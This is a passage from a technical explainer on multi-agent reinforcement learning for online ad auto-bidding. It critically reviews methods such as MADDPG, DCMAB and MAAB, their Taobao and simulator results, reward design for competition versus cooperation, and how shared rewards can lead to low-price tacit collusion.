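The second step makes old data usable. The memory records what the rivals did at the time, but the target value depends on what they would do next under their recent policies. The actor's update is more vulnerable to outdated data because the fifth step still takes the rivals' actions from memory. If the rivals have since raised their bids, the actor is partly learning to beat bids they no longer make.

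Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in small simulated games. In a chase between slower predators and faster prey, predators trained with MADDPG caught prey trained with DDPG 16.1 times per episode. Predators trained with DDPG caught prey trained with MADDPG 10.3 times. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the critic's input grows with the number of agents.

### Adapting the method to Taobao

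Jin and colleagues adapted MADDPG for Taobao in two main ways and called the result Distributed Coordinated Multi-Agent Bidding, or DCMAB. First, each agent bids for a group of merchants, which keeps the number of agents small. Second, the system combines results from many machines once per interval, which is an hour in the experiments, and stores them as one training step. Page loads come quickly and the machines handle them in parallel, so recording a step for every impression would be impractical.

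At the start of the hour, the actor for merchant group i calculates an action a_ij for each group j of shoppers. With three groups of each, this gives nine actions. The system then adapts the action to each impression using the shopper's predicted conversion rate (pCVR):

α = a_ij × (pCVR / the merchant's average pCVR over the past seven days).

The system limits α to between −0.9 and 0.9 and multiplies the merchant's bid by 1 + α. If a merchant bids ¥2.00, the action is 0.3, and the shopper's pCVR is 3% against an average of 2%, α is 0.45 and the final bid is ¥2.90. For an average shopper, the final bid would be ¥2.60.

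When an agent uses a negative action to save money, the formula cuts its bids most on the most promising impressions. With an action of −0.3, the bid falls to ¥1.40 for the average shopper but to ¥1.10 for the more promising one.

Summarising an hour in one step also hides which shoppers arrived. The same nine actions could bring high sales in one hour and low sales in the next because the mix of shoppers changed. DCMAB's critic therefore receives an extra input d, the share of the hour's bids to which each of the nine actions applied. Although d is known only after the hour ends, the critic can use it because the critic is needed only in training.

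With these inputs, the critic's loss, target value and actor update have the same form as in MADDPG, except that the actor's update sums the effects of its actions over all three shopper groups. Jin and colleagues' formula for the distributed loss also multiplies the critic's current estimate by γ. This extra factor is missing from their general formula and looks like a misprint. Taken literally, it would cancel the discounting of future rewards.

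### What the actors know when they bid

| | MADDPG | DCMAB |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, in training and when bidding | Its own observation | Spending and sales so far of every merchant group, split by shopper group; features of the shopper group |
| Critic, in training only | State information, such as all observations; all agents' actions | The same spending and sales; features of all shopper groups; all agents' actions; how often each action applied |
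| Added for each impression when bidding | Nothing | The shopper's pCVR relative to the merchant's average |

Each actor in DCMAB chooses its own actions, but it needs up-to-date figures on how much its rivals have spent and sold. Execution is therefore less decentralised than in MADDPG, where an actor could run on a machine with no connection to the others.

Taobao records both sales and ad spending because it hosts the merchants' shops. A search engine records what its advertisers spend, but many of their sales happen on their own websites, so it would depend on advertisers to report those sales. It could still train agents on clicks, which it can count itself.

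An outside firm bidding for one advertiser has much less information. In the auction that Lu and colleagues simulate, the winner learns the second-highest bid and the losers learn only that they lost. In a partial remedy from Lowe and colleagues, each agent learns a model of every other agent's policy and uses the models' predictions to calculate the target value. In one of their cooperative tasks, this worked as well as knowing the true policies, even though the models were imperfect. But fitting the models requires examples of what each rival observed and did, and an outside bidder has neither.

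Such a firm could still train its agent against invented rivals in a simulator and then deploy an actor that sees only its own account. But the agent might learn to exploit those particular rivals. To reduce this risk, Lowe and colleagues train several sub-policies for each agent and pick one at random in each episode, so that no agent can rely on a fixed opponent. Agents trained this way beat single-policy agents in the team's competitive games. DCMAB's published algorithm trains only one actor for each group.

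### The test on Taobao's logs

Jin and colleagues tested DCMAB by replaying logs from a section of the Taobao app's home page with three ad slots. They trained the agents on a one-in-twenty sample of the first three hours of 10 January 2018 and tested them on the same hours of the following day, with about 213,000 impressions. An episode had only three steps, one for each hour. They set budgets at a third of what merchants would have spent with their manual bids and no budget limit. Each agent's reward was its own group's sales.

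They compared DCMAB with the merchants' manual bids and three learning methods:

- A contextual bandit sees the other agents' actions but treats each step in isolation, so it doesn't plan how to spread the budget over time.
- A2C is an actor-critic method with no replay memory, and its critic does not see rivals' actions.
- DDPG has a replay memory, but its critic does not see rivals' actions either.

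The table shows merchants' sales in yuan, with the mean and standard deviation over four runs for the learning methods.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual bids | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
| Contextual bandit | 281 ± 21 | 1,300 ± 50 | 4,422 ± 171 | 6,003 ± 123 |
| A2C | 238 ± 7 | 872 ± 104 | 7,365 ± 2,387 | 8,477 ± 2,427 |
| DDPG | 1,333 ± 1,471 | 7,938 ± 2,538 | 7,087 ± 4,311 | 16,359 ± 1,818 |
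| DCMAB | 1,590 ± 891 | 4,763 ± 721 | 11,845 ± 1,291 | 18,199 ± 757 |

DCMAB produced more than three times the sales of manual bidding while spending almost the same amount, since every method used over 99% of the total budget. DDPG, which has no central critic, achieved 86% of this gain, so most of it did not come from the critic. The largest jump was from A2C to DDPG, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the replay memory. The bandit's weak result suggests that seeing rivals' actions is of little use to an agent that cannot plan its budget.

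DCMAB's average total was 11% higher than DDPG's, but four runs are too few to establish that the difference is real. If the runs are independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −900 to +4,600 yuan. On average, groups 1 and 3 sold more under DCMAB than under DDPG, while group 2 sold 40% less.

The evidence that DCMAB gives more consistent results is somewhat better, since its standard deviation was smaller for every group and for the total. DDPG's runs differed mainly in which group did well. The standard deviation of DDPG's total was 1,818, whereas it would have been about 5,200 if the groups' sales had varied independently, so one group's gains largely offset another's losses. Still, with four runs per method, a difference in spread as large as the one between the two totals could occur by chance.

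DDPG is also a stronger baseline than the label "single-agent" suggests, because its critic receives the market state, including every group's spending and sales, though not the rivals' actions. The test therefore measures how much those actions help a critic that already has substantial information about the competition. An outside bidder without that information might gain more from a central critic, if it could train one.

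Some details of the test favour DCMAB or leave its advantage unclear. Jin and colleagues chose three groups because DCMAB performed best with three or four. In their results, DDPG paid slightly less per click overall than DCMAB (24.3% of the manual cost against 24.8%), although they write that DCMAB paid less than the other methods. Real shoppers never saw the re-ranked ads, so the simulator calculated sales from the same predicted rates that guided the bids, which meant that errors in those predictions could not lower any method's score.

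### A retest with a thousand agents

Mou and colleagues included DCMAB in a much larger test in 2026, with 1,000 agents and 70,000 impressions in the AuctionNet simulator. Their single-agent baseline, USCB, also trains with DDPG, so comparing DCMAB with USCB is similar to the comparison in the 2018 test. They measured social welfare, the total value won by all advertisers, over ten runs.

DCMAB reached 4,761.6 ± 104.7 and the single-agent method 4,722.5 ± 42.2, a difference of less than 1% that could easily be due to chance. DCMAB's results varied about two and a half times as much from run to run, the opposite of the 2018 finding. With ten runs of each method, this gap in variability is unlikely to be due to chance. However, agents trained with DCMAB had less to gain by changing their policies, which is relevant to stability.

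The smaller gain may be due to scale. A critic that took in 1,000 separate actions would be hard to train, so DCMAB puts advertisers into a few groups. Mou and colleagues argue that this ignores competition within each group. Neither comparison is neutral, though, since both come from Alibaba and each introduced a new method that outperformed the others.

### Does a central critic make the actor's updates noisier?

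Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a central critic moves noise from the critic's training to the actor's updates. In the example of the ¥6 bid, a critic that receives only the agent's own bid averages over the rival's behaviour, so it supplies the value 5 at every actor update. A central critic supplies 10 or 0, depending on the rival's bid. The average is the same, but the variance of 25 is now in the actor's updates instead of the critic's training.

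Lyu and colleagues prove that, once the critics have learned the true values, central and separate critics give the actor the same update on average, and that the update's variance is at least as large with a central critic. They prove this for agents that all share one reward and whose actors sample actions from learned probabilities.

A central critic therefore does not by itself teach agents to cooperate. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first action, they receive 11, but a player who chooses it gets −30 if the partner picks the second and 0 if the partner picks the third. Against a partner choosing at random, the first action yields −6.3 on average and the third yields 3.7. Both actors therefore move toward the third action and end up with a payoff of 5. The central critic soon learns that 11 is possible,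 but the actors rarely receive updates that reflect it.

Although a central critic adds variance to the actor's updates, it learns more easily because it does not have to average over rivals' unseen actions, and it adapts faster when their policies change. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between error in the critic and noise in the actor's updates. In their experiments, the two kinds of critic performed about equally on most tasks, and the central critic was less stable on a few. In a game of catching a moving target, the central critic's relative performance fell as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 and the agents' observations became more varied.

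Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise. COMA, a method Amato describes, subtracts the average value of the agent's possible actions while holding the others' actions fixed. Suppose the agent bids ¥6 or ¥8 equally often. When the rival bids ¥5, both bids win, so the average is 10 and the ¥6 bid scores 10 − 10 = 0. When the rival bids ¥7, only ¥8 wins, so the average is 5 and the ¥6 bid scores 0 − 5 = −5. The variance of the ¥6 bid's score falls from 25 to 6.25, and the actor learns to bid higher only from auctions in which a higher bid would have changed the result. A critic that takes only the agent's own bid as input would score the ¥6 bid −2.5 every time, which gives the same mean with no variance, provided that the critic's estimates are up to date.

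The objection is probably weaker for DCMAB than for bidders in general. DCMAB's actors are deterministic and all see the same spending and sales, so in a given state a rival's action varies only because of exploration noise and old entries in the replay memory. If agents could not see one another's budgets, a rival's bid would be much less predictable, and a central critic would pass that uncertainty on to the actor.

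Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to critics that are given the true state of the game instead of the agents' histories of observations. When agents have only a partial view, such a critic can push the actors' updates in the wrong direction on average. They recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories. They advise using separate critics by default where centralised training is cumbersome or impossible, for instance because there is no simulator, and many outside bidders are in that position.

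### Alternatives and recent work

Amato writes that MADDPG is "no longer widely used", although many later methods have adopted its central critic. Some of the main alternatives suit competitors, while others suit only teams.

Agents with a common goal can share one critic, which estimates the total reward and trains every actor to increase it. The four channel agents in He and colleagues' bidder for Meituan learn this way. Rival advertisers have no common goal unless the platform imposes one through the reward.

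Value factorisation also assumes that the agents work as a team. In QMIX, a well-known method of this kind, each agent has its own Q function, and a mixing network combines the agents' values into an estimate for the whole team. The weights on these values cannot be negative, so when each agent picks its own best action, the combination is also the team's best. This lets the agents act separately.

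The positive weights are a poor fit for auctions. Suppose an agency has two clients who value an impression at ¥10 and ¥8, and the highest outside bid is ¥2. If only the first client bids, the agency's clients gain a total of 10 − 2 = ¥8. If only the second bids, they gain ¥6. If both bid their values, the first wins but pays the second's bid, so they gain ¥2. The second client's bid therefore raises the total if the first stays out and lowers it if the first bids. QMIX can't represent all of these totals, because it must rank the second client's actions in the same order whatever the first client does. A later method, QPLEX, can represent them. Both methods choose from a list of actions, so a platform would have to restrict multipliers to a fixed set of values.

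MAPPO combines a central critic with proximal policy optimization, which limits how much a policy can change in one update. Amato describes it as very popular. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) notes that MAPPO, like MADDPG, can train a separate critic for each agent, which makes it suitable for competitors. MAPPO learns only from fresh experience, so each round of training requires new simulated auctions.

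Few of these options have a track record in ad auctions. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Mou and colleagues included QMIX or MAPPO in their comparisons. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) lists three studies of multi-agent reinforcement learning for auto-bidding in its review of earlier work, from 2018, 2021 and 2022. It also gives two reasons why unstable training is especially problematic in this field: there is no accurate way to evaluate a new policy offline, and testing one in a live market is expensive.

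Some recent work removes the critic altogether. In *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Safin, Khirianova and colleagues (2026) blame the alternating training of actor and critic for instability and sensitivity to noise. They adapt a method first developed for language models, which samples a group of attempts and scores each one relative to the others, so it needs no critic to estimate their value. However, they train only a single bidder, and removing the critic does not remove non-stationarity, because scores from earlier auctions still go out of date if rivals change their bids.

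Mou and colleagues keep centralised training but replace the critic with a planner. The planner uses past auctions, where every agent's budget and the value of every impression are known, to search for a set of multipliers that gives high social welfare while leaving no agent with much to gain by changing its own multiplier. A neural network trained on the planner's multipliers then predicts each agent's multiplier from the impressions that have arrived so far, updating it 96 times per episode. The agents therefore do not have to find good multipliers through trial and error against one another.

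In the comparison with 1,000 agents, this method reached its highest social welfare, 5,572.3 ± 63.8, when it enforced the equilibrium condition most loosely. This was 17% more than DCMAB. With the strictest setting, social welfare was 4,692.5 ± 63.5, slightly below DCMAB's. The planner needs every advertiser's budget and values, so only a platform, or someone with an equally detailed simulator, could train the network this way.

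## Choosing the reward: competition, cooperation and mixtures of the two

A critic learns to predict whatever reward the designer chooses, whether or not it sees the other agents' bids. Agents learn to compete when each one's reward is the value it wins for its own advertiser, and to cooperate when they all receive the total value won by everyone. The designer can switch between these rewards without changing the auction, the observations or the learning algorithm.

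Wen and colleagues treat competition and cooperation as settings of one training reward. With self-interested reward, agent i receives r_i, the value it wins. With shared reward, every agent receives r_tot = r_1 + … + r_n, the social welfare of that step.

Suppose A values an impression at ¥10 and B values it at ¥6. Under self-interested reward, B earns 6 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so it will outbid A if it can afford to. Under shared reward, B earns 6 if it wins and 10 if A wins, so it prefers to lose. It also prefers to bid low. If B bids ¥5, A pays ¥5, but if B bids nothing, A keeps that money for later impressions, whose value also counts towards B's reward. Neither reward includes what the platform earns, so the agents have no reason to protect its revenue.

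### When the bidders have one owner

A shared reward is the natural choice if one party owns all the bidders. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Method for Impression Allocation in Online Display Advertising* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies a publisher that has promised fixed numbers of impressions to some advertisers and sells the rest by auction. Each contract becomes an agent that bids on the publisher's behalf. All the agents receive the same reward, which is the publisher's yield. This yield is the sum of auction revenue, contract revenue after penalties for missed deliveries, and a score for the quality of the impressions that the contracts receive.

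On logs from five publishers, these agents reached 92% of the best possible yield on average, against 88% for a conventional feedback controller. For one publisher, their total yield was 5% higher than the controller's, but they earned much less from contracts. Contract revenue was 2,999 in the paper's rescaled units, against 6,772 under the controller, while auction revenue was 13,671 against 8,797. The reward measured only total yield. The best possible plan would have kept contract revenue at 6,701, so the agents gave up more of it than they needed to.

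A publisher can accept such a trade because it collects both kinds of revenue, but separate advertisers can't unless someone compensates the losers. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2025) uses the same model for one advertiser whose several ads bid in coordination and for several advertisers whose auto-bidders coordinate with one another. In the second case, however, when an agent gives way, its own client loses an impression.

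### Two agents with unequal budgets

Wen and colleagues compared the two rewards in a simulated market with two agents. Both were independent learners, meaning that each agent's value estimate used only its own observation and bid. Agent 1 received a fixed share of a total budget and agent 2 received the rest. Both drew their impression values from the same normal distribution, with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The researchers tested several total budgets and several splits, training the agents for 50,000 episodes each time.

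The first two rows of the results table cover four total budgets, and the last two cover three ways of splitting the largest budget.

| | Self-interested reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value won by agent 1 with 70% of the budget | 39, 38, 41, 36 | 35, 38, 33, 33 |
| Value won by agent 1 with 30% of the budget | 20, 16, 17, 22 | 20, 25, 28, 30 |
| Social welfare, largest total budget | 57, 56, 58 | 64, 64, 64 |
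| Platform revenue, largest total budget | 69, 85, 71 | 28, 26, 30 |

Under self-interested reward, agent 1 won 36 to 41 units of value with 70% of the budget, while agent 2 won 16 to 21. Both agents drew values from the same distribution, so giving each impression to whichever agent valued it more would have split the total about evenly. The richer agent was therefore buying many impressions that were worth more to its rival. Shared reward corrected much of this, raising welfare by 10–14% at the largest budget, and the agent with 30% of the budget won up to 30 units instead of at most 22.

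Platform revenue fell by 58–69% at the same time. Wen and colleagues attribute this to collusion, as the agents had learned to bid low and save their budgets.

The paper gives no measure of variation between training runs for this experiment, but its design allows a rough check. Agent 1 with 30% of the budget faces the same problem as agent 2 with 30%. Under self-interested reward, they won 20, 16, 17 and 22 in one case and 19, 19, 16 and 21 in the other, so equivalent situations gave results up to 3 units apart. The welfare gains of 6 to 8 units exceed that difference, and the drop in revenue far exceeds it.

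These effects may not be the same size in a real market. A normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1 produces a negative value about 31% of the time, and Wen and colleagues do not explain how an impression can have negative value or how the agents should treat one that does.

### Shared reward on Taobao's logs

Jin and colleagues ran the same comparison with DCMAB, their central-critic method, on the three groups of Taobao merchants. They also introduced shared reward one group at a time, while the remaining groups used manual bids. The table shows merchants' sales in yuan.

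| Groups that learn | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (manual bids) | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
| Group 1, shared reward | 4,040 ± 2,732 | 806 ± 28 | 4,157 ± 145 | 9,004 ± 2,728 |
| Groups 1 and 2, shared reward | 3,370 ± 218 | 7,088 ± 395 | 4,110 ± 16 | 14,569 ± 195 |
| All, shared reward | 1,185 ± 1,359 | 698 ± 100 | 17,617 ± 2,583 | 19,501 ± 1,144 |
| All, self-interested reward | 1,590 ± 891 | 4,763 ± 721 | 11,845 ± 1,291 | 18,199 ± 757 |

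When all three groups were learning, shared reward raised total sales by 7%, from 18,199 to 19,501 yuan. This difference could be due to chance, since with four runs of each version its 95% confidence interval is about −440 to +3,040 yuan.

The change in who made the sales is much clearer. Group 2's sales fell from 4,763 to 698, below what it sold with manual bids, while group 3's share of the total rose from 65% to 90%. In the two-agent experiment, shared reward had made the outcome more equal. The difference probably comes from how much the impressions are worth to each bidder. Two agents with the same distribution of values produce the highest total when they split the impressions about evenly. On Taobao, some merchants' ads bring in far more sales per impression than others, so maximizing the total means concentrating impressions on those merchants.

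Each step in the rise from 5,347 yuan to 9,004, 14,569 and finally 19,501 replaces one group's manual bids with learned ones as well as adding coordination, though Jin and colleagues present the rise as the effect of coordination. Learning with self-interested reward accounts for 12,852 yuan, or 91%, of the 14,154 yuan gain from manual bidding to full coordination. Isolating the effect of coordination at the intermediate steps would require a matching test in which groups 1 and 2 learn from their own sales.

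The steps do show how the agents affect one another. When only group 1 learned, its average sales rose by 3,809 yuan while the other two groups lost a combined 153 yuan, so the gain came mostly from better use of the impressions rather than from rivals' sales. When group 3 joined, groups 1 and 2 lost most of what they had gained. An agent rewarded only for its own sales would have learned to try to win those sales back, but these agents were rewarded for the total.

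Platform revenue did not fall in this test. Agents with a shared reward spent more than 99% of the merchants' budgets at every budget level Jin and colleagues tried. This may be partly because DCMAB could not reduce a bid below a tenth of the merchant's manual bid. That limit is not a full explanation, since cutting bids by nine-tenths would still have lowered prices a great deal.

### A thousand ads in live search auctions

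Both of these experiments were simulations. A test in Alibaba's live search auctions used a reward with a private and a common part. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, gave each ad its own agent. Once an hour, the agent chose one of 100 multipliers, and the system bid that multiplier times the predicted conversion rate in every auction. The agent's reward was the value of the purchases the ad brought in. They compared this method with the platform's existing one, which bids by keyword, and measured purchases per unit of advertising cost.

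The first experiment used ten ads that had no keywords in common, so the learning agents bid against other advertisers but never against one another. Purchases per unit of cost rose by 35.04% on average. Results for individual ads ranged from −9.79% to +65.19%. Their simple mean is 29.3%, so the published average is probably weighted by sales or spending.

Zhao and colleagues then ran 1,000 ads for one day, 5 February 2018, with many of the agents competing against one another. They tested one version that used only the private reward and another that added a cooperative term, the total reward of all the agents.

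| Change relative to keyword bidding | Private reward only | With cooperative term |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases per unit of cost | +6.29% | +13.01% |
| Conversion rate | +3.12% | +12.62% |
| Cost per click | −3.36% | −0.74% |

Rawat reads the test as showing that independent learners erode their own gains when they share an auction, and that a cooperative term restores those gains. The fall from 35.04% to 6.29% only weakly supports the first claim, because the ten ads may have had more room for improvement than the thousand. The comparison between 6.29% and 13.01% is better evidence for the second, since both versions ran on the same day with the same ads, but it covers only that day, and Zhao and colleagues report no measure of variation.

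Cost per click fell less with the cooperative term than without it, so the agents did not gain by pushing prices down. Advertisers outside the experiment may have prevented that, because they would have won the impressions if all 1,000 agents had bid low.

Zhao and colleagues do not state the weight of the cooperative term, which determines whether an agent ever lets another win. Suppose agent i's reward is r_i + w × r_tot, and two agents value an impression at 1 and 0.75. The second agent earns 0.75 + 0.75w if it wins and w if it loses to the first, so it prefers to lose only if w is greater than 3. With a smaller weight, it still tries to outbid an agent that values the impression a third more than it does.

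A very large weight also makes it hard for an agent to learn whether its own bid helped. If 1,000 ads have purchases that vary independently and by similar amounts, one ad's purchases account for only about a thousandth of the variance in the total, so an agent trained on the total alone would need a great deal of data to detect the effect of its bid. The private term gives it a much clearer signal.

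### Dividing the total according to bids

Wen and colleagues mix competition and cooperation in another way. Their system, MAAB (Multi-Agent reinforcement learning framework for Auto-Bidding), gives each agent a share w_i of the total reward:

r_i^train = w_i × r_tot, where w_i = exp(b_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(b_j / τ).

This formula, called a softmax, turns the bids into shares that add up to one, with larger shares for higher bids. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in bids affects the shares. With two agents, agent 1's share is 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_1 − b_2) / τ)), so it depends only on the difference between the bids divided by τ.

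Suppose the bids are 3 and 2, and the impression is worth 10 to the winner.

| τ | Winner's share | Winner's reward | Loser's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 9.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 7.31 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 5.62 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 5.02 | 4.98 |

At a very low temperature, the winner receives almost everything, as with self-interested reward. At a very high temperature, each of the n agents receives about 1/n of the total. This has the same effect as shared reward, because dividing every reward by the same number does not change which bid is best.

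Between these extremes, a losing agent can increase its reward by raising its bid, even if it still loses. At τ = 1, a loser that bids 2.9 instead of 2 increases its share from 26.9% to 47.5% and its reward from 2.69 to 4.75. The total value is unchanged, but the winner now pays 2.9. Wen and colleagues intend this effect because they treat an agent's bid as a sign of how much it contributes to platform revenue. The formula counteracts the low bids that shared reward encourages. With a simple weighted sum of private and total reward, the loser would gain nothing from the higher bid in that auction.

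### A threshold for the temperature

Wen and colleagues give a theorem about how large τ must be for two agents to cooperate. Agent 1 values the impression at v_1 and agent 2 at a lower v_2, and both must bid between b_min and b_max. The agents cooperate if agent 1 bids at least as much as agent 2, and in the theorem agent 1 wins ties.

The proof compares agent 2's best outcomes from losing and from winning:

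1. If agent 2 loses, it can receive at most half of v_1, which happens when it matches agent 1's bid.
2. If agent 2 wins, it does best when it bids b_max and agent 1 bids b_min. Its reward is then v_2 / (1 + exp((b_min − b_max) / τ)).
3. Losing is at least as good if exp((b_min − b_max) / τ) ≥ 2v_2 / v_1 − 1.
4. When v_1 is at least twice v_2, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the condition always holds. Otherwise, taking logarithms gives

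τ ≥ (b_min − b_max) / log(2v_2 / v_1 − 1).

The printed theorem has this fraction upside down. The error is in the preprint and in the version that Wen and colleagues published at the WSDM conference, in both the main text and the appendix. The printed formula can't be right because τ must have the same units as a bid for b/τ to be a pure number, and the printed threshold has units of one over a bid.

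With bids from 0 to 5 and values of 1 and 0.75, the proof gives a threshold of 7.2, but the printed formula gives 0.14. If agent 1 bids 0, agent 2 earns 0.5 by also bidding 0 and letting agent 1 win. If agent 2 instead bids 5 and wins, it earns 0.75 at τ = 0.14, 0.58 at τ = 4 and 0.50 at τ = 7.2. Winning is therefore better for agent 2 until τ reaches 7.2, which agrees with the proof.

Wen and colleagues set τ to 4 in their main experiments. Under the printed formula, this is more than enough for cooperation when the values are 1 and 0.75, but under the proof it is enough only if the lower value is below about 64% of the higher one.

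Even with the formula corrected, the theorem does not predict how the agents will bid, because its proof finds agent 2's best outcome by optimising over both agents' bids. Agent 1 would not bid 0, since a higher bid increases its share and, if it wins as a result, also raises the total from v_2 to v_1. Its best bid is therefore the maximum, 5, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can't outbid that, and its own share grows with its bid, so its best reply is also 5. At every positive τ, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to bid 5.

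The theorem's conclusion that agent 1 bids at least as much as agent 2 still holds in this equilibrium, but τ plays no role, and the platform charges the highest possible price. The result also depends on how the auction breaks ties. If it broke them at random, agent 2 would do better at τ = 4 by bidding slightly less than 5, which would ensure that agent 1 won. Wen and colleagues note that exact ties are rare in practice, and that at very low temperatures agent 2 may therefore compete even if v_1 is more than twice v_2.

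The theorem covers a single auction without budgets. Over a whole day, an agent that always bid the maximum could run out of money early, so the best bids may be lower and τ may matter. Wen and colleagues tested this on Alibaba data, using the reward split alone. Welfare was 99.6 with self-interested reward, 101.2 at τ = 2, 103.1 at τ = 4 and 101.9 with shared reward. As intended, raising the temperature reduced platform revenue, from 79.3 with self-interested reward to 74.8 at τ = 2 and 57.5 with shared reward. Each figure is an average of only three runs, too few to show that welfare peaks at τ = 4.

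### MAAB's results offline and live

The full MAAB system combines the reward split with bidding bars, which are minimum bids used only in training. An agent that bids below its bar gets no reward. Wen and colleagues tested the system on six hours of search auctions from 18 November 2020. They sampled one in 150 of the 705,140 impressions for training and the same fraction for testing. Three agents represented groups of advertisers who wanted clicks, purchases or additions to shopping carts. They measured welfare by adding up the percentage of its available value that each group won, so one percent of the available clicks counted as much as one percent of the available purchases.

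The comparison included manual bids and a single-agent method, which trained each agent as if the others would keep their manual bids. In the test with unequal budgets, the groups' budgets were in the ratio 1.5 to 0.5 to 1. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Welfare, equal budgets | Platform revenue, equal budgets | Welfare, unequal budgets | Platform revenue, unequal budgets |
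|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual bids | 64.5 | 16.9 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Single-agent training | 101.0 ± 2.5 | 68.3 ± 6.7 | 97.0 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 5.2 |
| Self-interested reward | 104.1 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 1.2 | 99.6 ± 0.6 | 85.0 ± 2.9 |
| Shared reward | 104.3 ± 2.3 | 66.9 ± 10.2 | 103.0 ± 2.4 | 52.9 ± 12.4 |
| MAAB | 105.3 ± 1.3 | 80.6 ± 3.2 | 103.4 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 3.6 |

With equal budgets, the choice of reward made little difference to welfare. MAAB led self-interested reward by 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to +3.9. With unequal budgets, it led by 3.8, with an interval of about 2.3 to 5.3, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. This fits the two-agent experiment, where self-interested agents wasted value because the richer one outbid the poorer one.

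MAAB is meant to produce about as much welfare as shared reward while reducing platform revenue less. Its welfare was higher by 1.0 with equal budgets and 0.4 with unequal ones, which is not a clear improvement. The platform's average revenue was also higher under MAAB, by 13.7 and 16.1 respectively, but shared reward's revenue varied so much between runs that three runs are too few to confirm either difference. MAAB earned the platform less than self-interested reward did, by 7% with equal budgets and 19% with unequal ones.

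All the learned methods look expensive next to manual bidding. With equal budgets, self-interested agents won 61% more value than manual bids but paid more than five times as much. This is partly because Wen and colleagues set budgets at a quarter of what advertisers would pay if every agent bid its maximum, and scaled the unequal budgets from the same base. The agents' reward did not include payments, so saving money helped them only if they could spend it on other impressions. The drop in revenue under cooperation is therefore measured from a level far above what the manual bids produced.

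The live test ran on 1% of Taobao's display advertising traffic from 30 January to 3 February 2021. It compared MAAB with independent learners trained on self-interested reward, and Wen and colleagues scaled the independent learners' results to 100.

| | Self-interested reward | MAAB |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks group | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Purchases group | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Cart additions group | 20.4 | 21.4 |
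| Social welfare | 100.0 | 104.6 |
| Platform revenue | 100.0 | 96.1 |

Welfare rose by 4.6% and platform revenue fell by 3.9%, so advertisers won more value for less money. The value each group won rose by 4% to 5%. These figures are more persuasive than the simulated ones because they come from real auctions. However, the test lasted five days, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The test also compared whole systems, so it does not separate the effect of the reward split from that of the bidding bars.

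### What is central in MAAB

MAAB trains its agents together, but without a central critic. Each agent's Q function takes only that agent's observation and bid, as with any independent learner. The training system calculates the rewards from every agent's bid and the total value won. All the bidding agents share the same network parameters, with an extra input that identifies each agent. After training, an agent doesn't need the rewards or its rivals' bids.

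This design doesn't solve the problem of changing rivals, and the reward split adds to it. Suppose τ = 4 and an agent that values an impression at 10 wins it with a bid of 3. Its reward is 5.62 if its rival bid 2 and 6.22 if its rival bid 1, although it wins the same impression in both cases. If it loses, its reward depends on how much the winner valued the impression. The agent observes neither that value nor its rival's bid, so MAAB's Q functions can only average over these differences.

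DCMAB combines the same shared reward with a central critic that takes all agents' actions as input. No published comparison tests MAAB's reward with and without a central critic, so it is unclear how much performance MAAB loses by leaving one out.

Wu and colleagues address the same difficulty by changing the reward again. Their contract agents also learn only from their own observations. The reward for an action is the highest total yield of any past episode in which the agent took that action in that state, rather than the yield from the current step. A good action then keeps its credit even if other agents' mistakes spoil a later episode. On the logs of two publishers, with 25 and 68 agents, this method converged much faster than MADDPG. Wu and colleagues prove that it leads to the best policy if the same actions always have the same results. Real auctions don't meet this condition, so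 an action can earn a high reward because of one lucky day.

### Raising welfare without changing the reward

A platform can also leave the agents' goals self-interested and choose among the equilibria those goals allow, as Mou and colleagues designed their planner to do. In a small example, they show two equilibria whose welfare differs by 5.2%, about as much as MAAB gained in its live test. Choosing the better one raises total welfare without requiring any agent to act against its client's interests.

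Mou and colleagues leave platform revenue out of the planner's objective because, they argue, revenue at equilibrium always equals the sum of the advertisers' budgets. This is true only if every advertiser spends its whole budget. An agent that reaches the highest bid the platform allows may still have money left, and revenue can then differ between equilibria.

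## Low-price collusion and how training tries to prevent it

In Wen and colleagues' two-agent experiment, giving the agents a shared reward cut platform revenue by more than half, although they exchanged no messages. Economists call it tacit collusion when bidders keep prices below the competitive level without an agreement. With a shared reward, the designer's own objective rewards low bids, so better training won't remove them. Agents trained only on their own gains can also learn to bid low, but the cause is then how they learn, and a different auction rule or algorithm may be enough to stop it.

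### How a shared reward lowers bids

Suppose ten impressions arrive one after another in second-price auctions. A values each at ¥6 and has ¥20, B values each at ¥4, and each agent's reward is the total value that the two of them win. If B always bids ¥4, A buys five impressions and runs out of money, and B takes the other five, for a total of 5 × 6 + 5 × 4 = ¥50. If B bids ¥2, A can buy all ten, for a total of ¥60. The agents can discover this separately:

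1. While exploring, B bids ¥2 instead of its usual ¥4. A still wins, so the reward for that step doesn't change.
2. A has paid ¥2 less and can afford more impressions later, so B's estimate of what a low bid is worth rises.
3. B bids low more often. A can then lower its own bids too, since it only has to stay above B.

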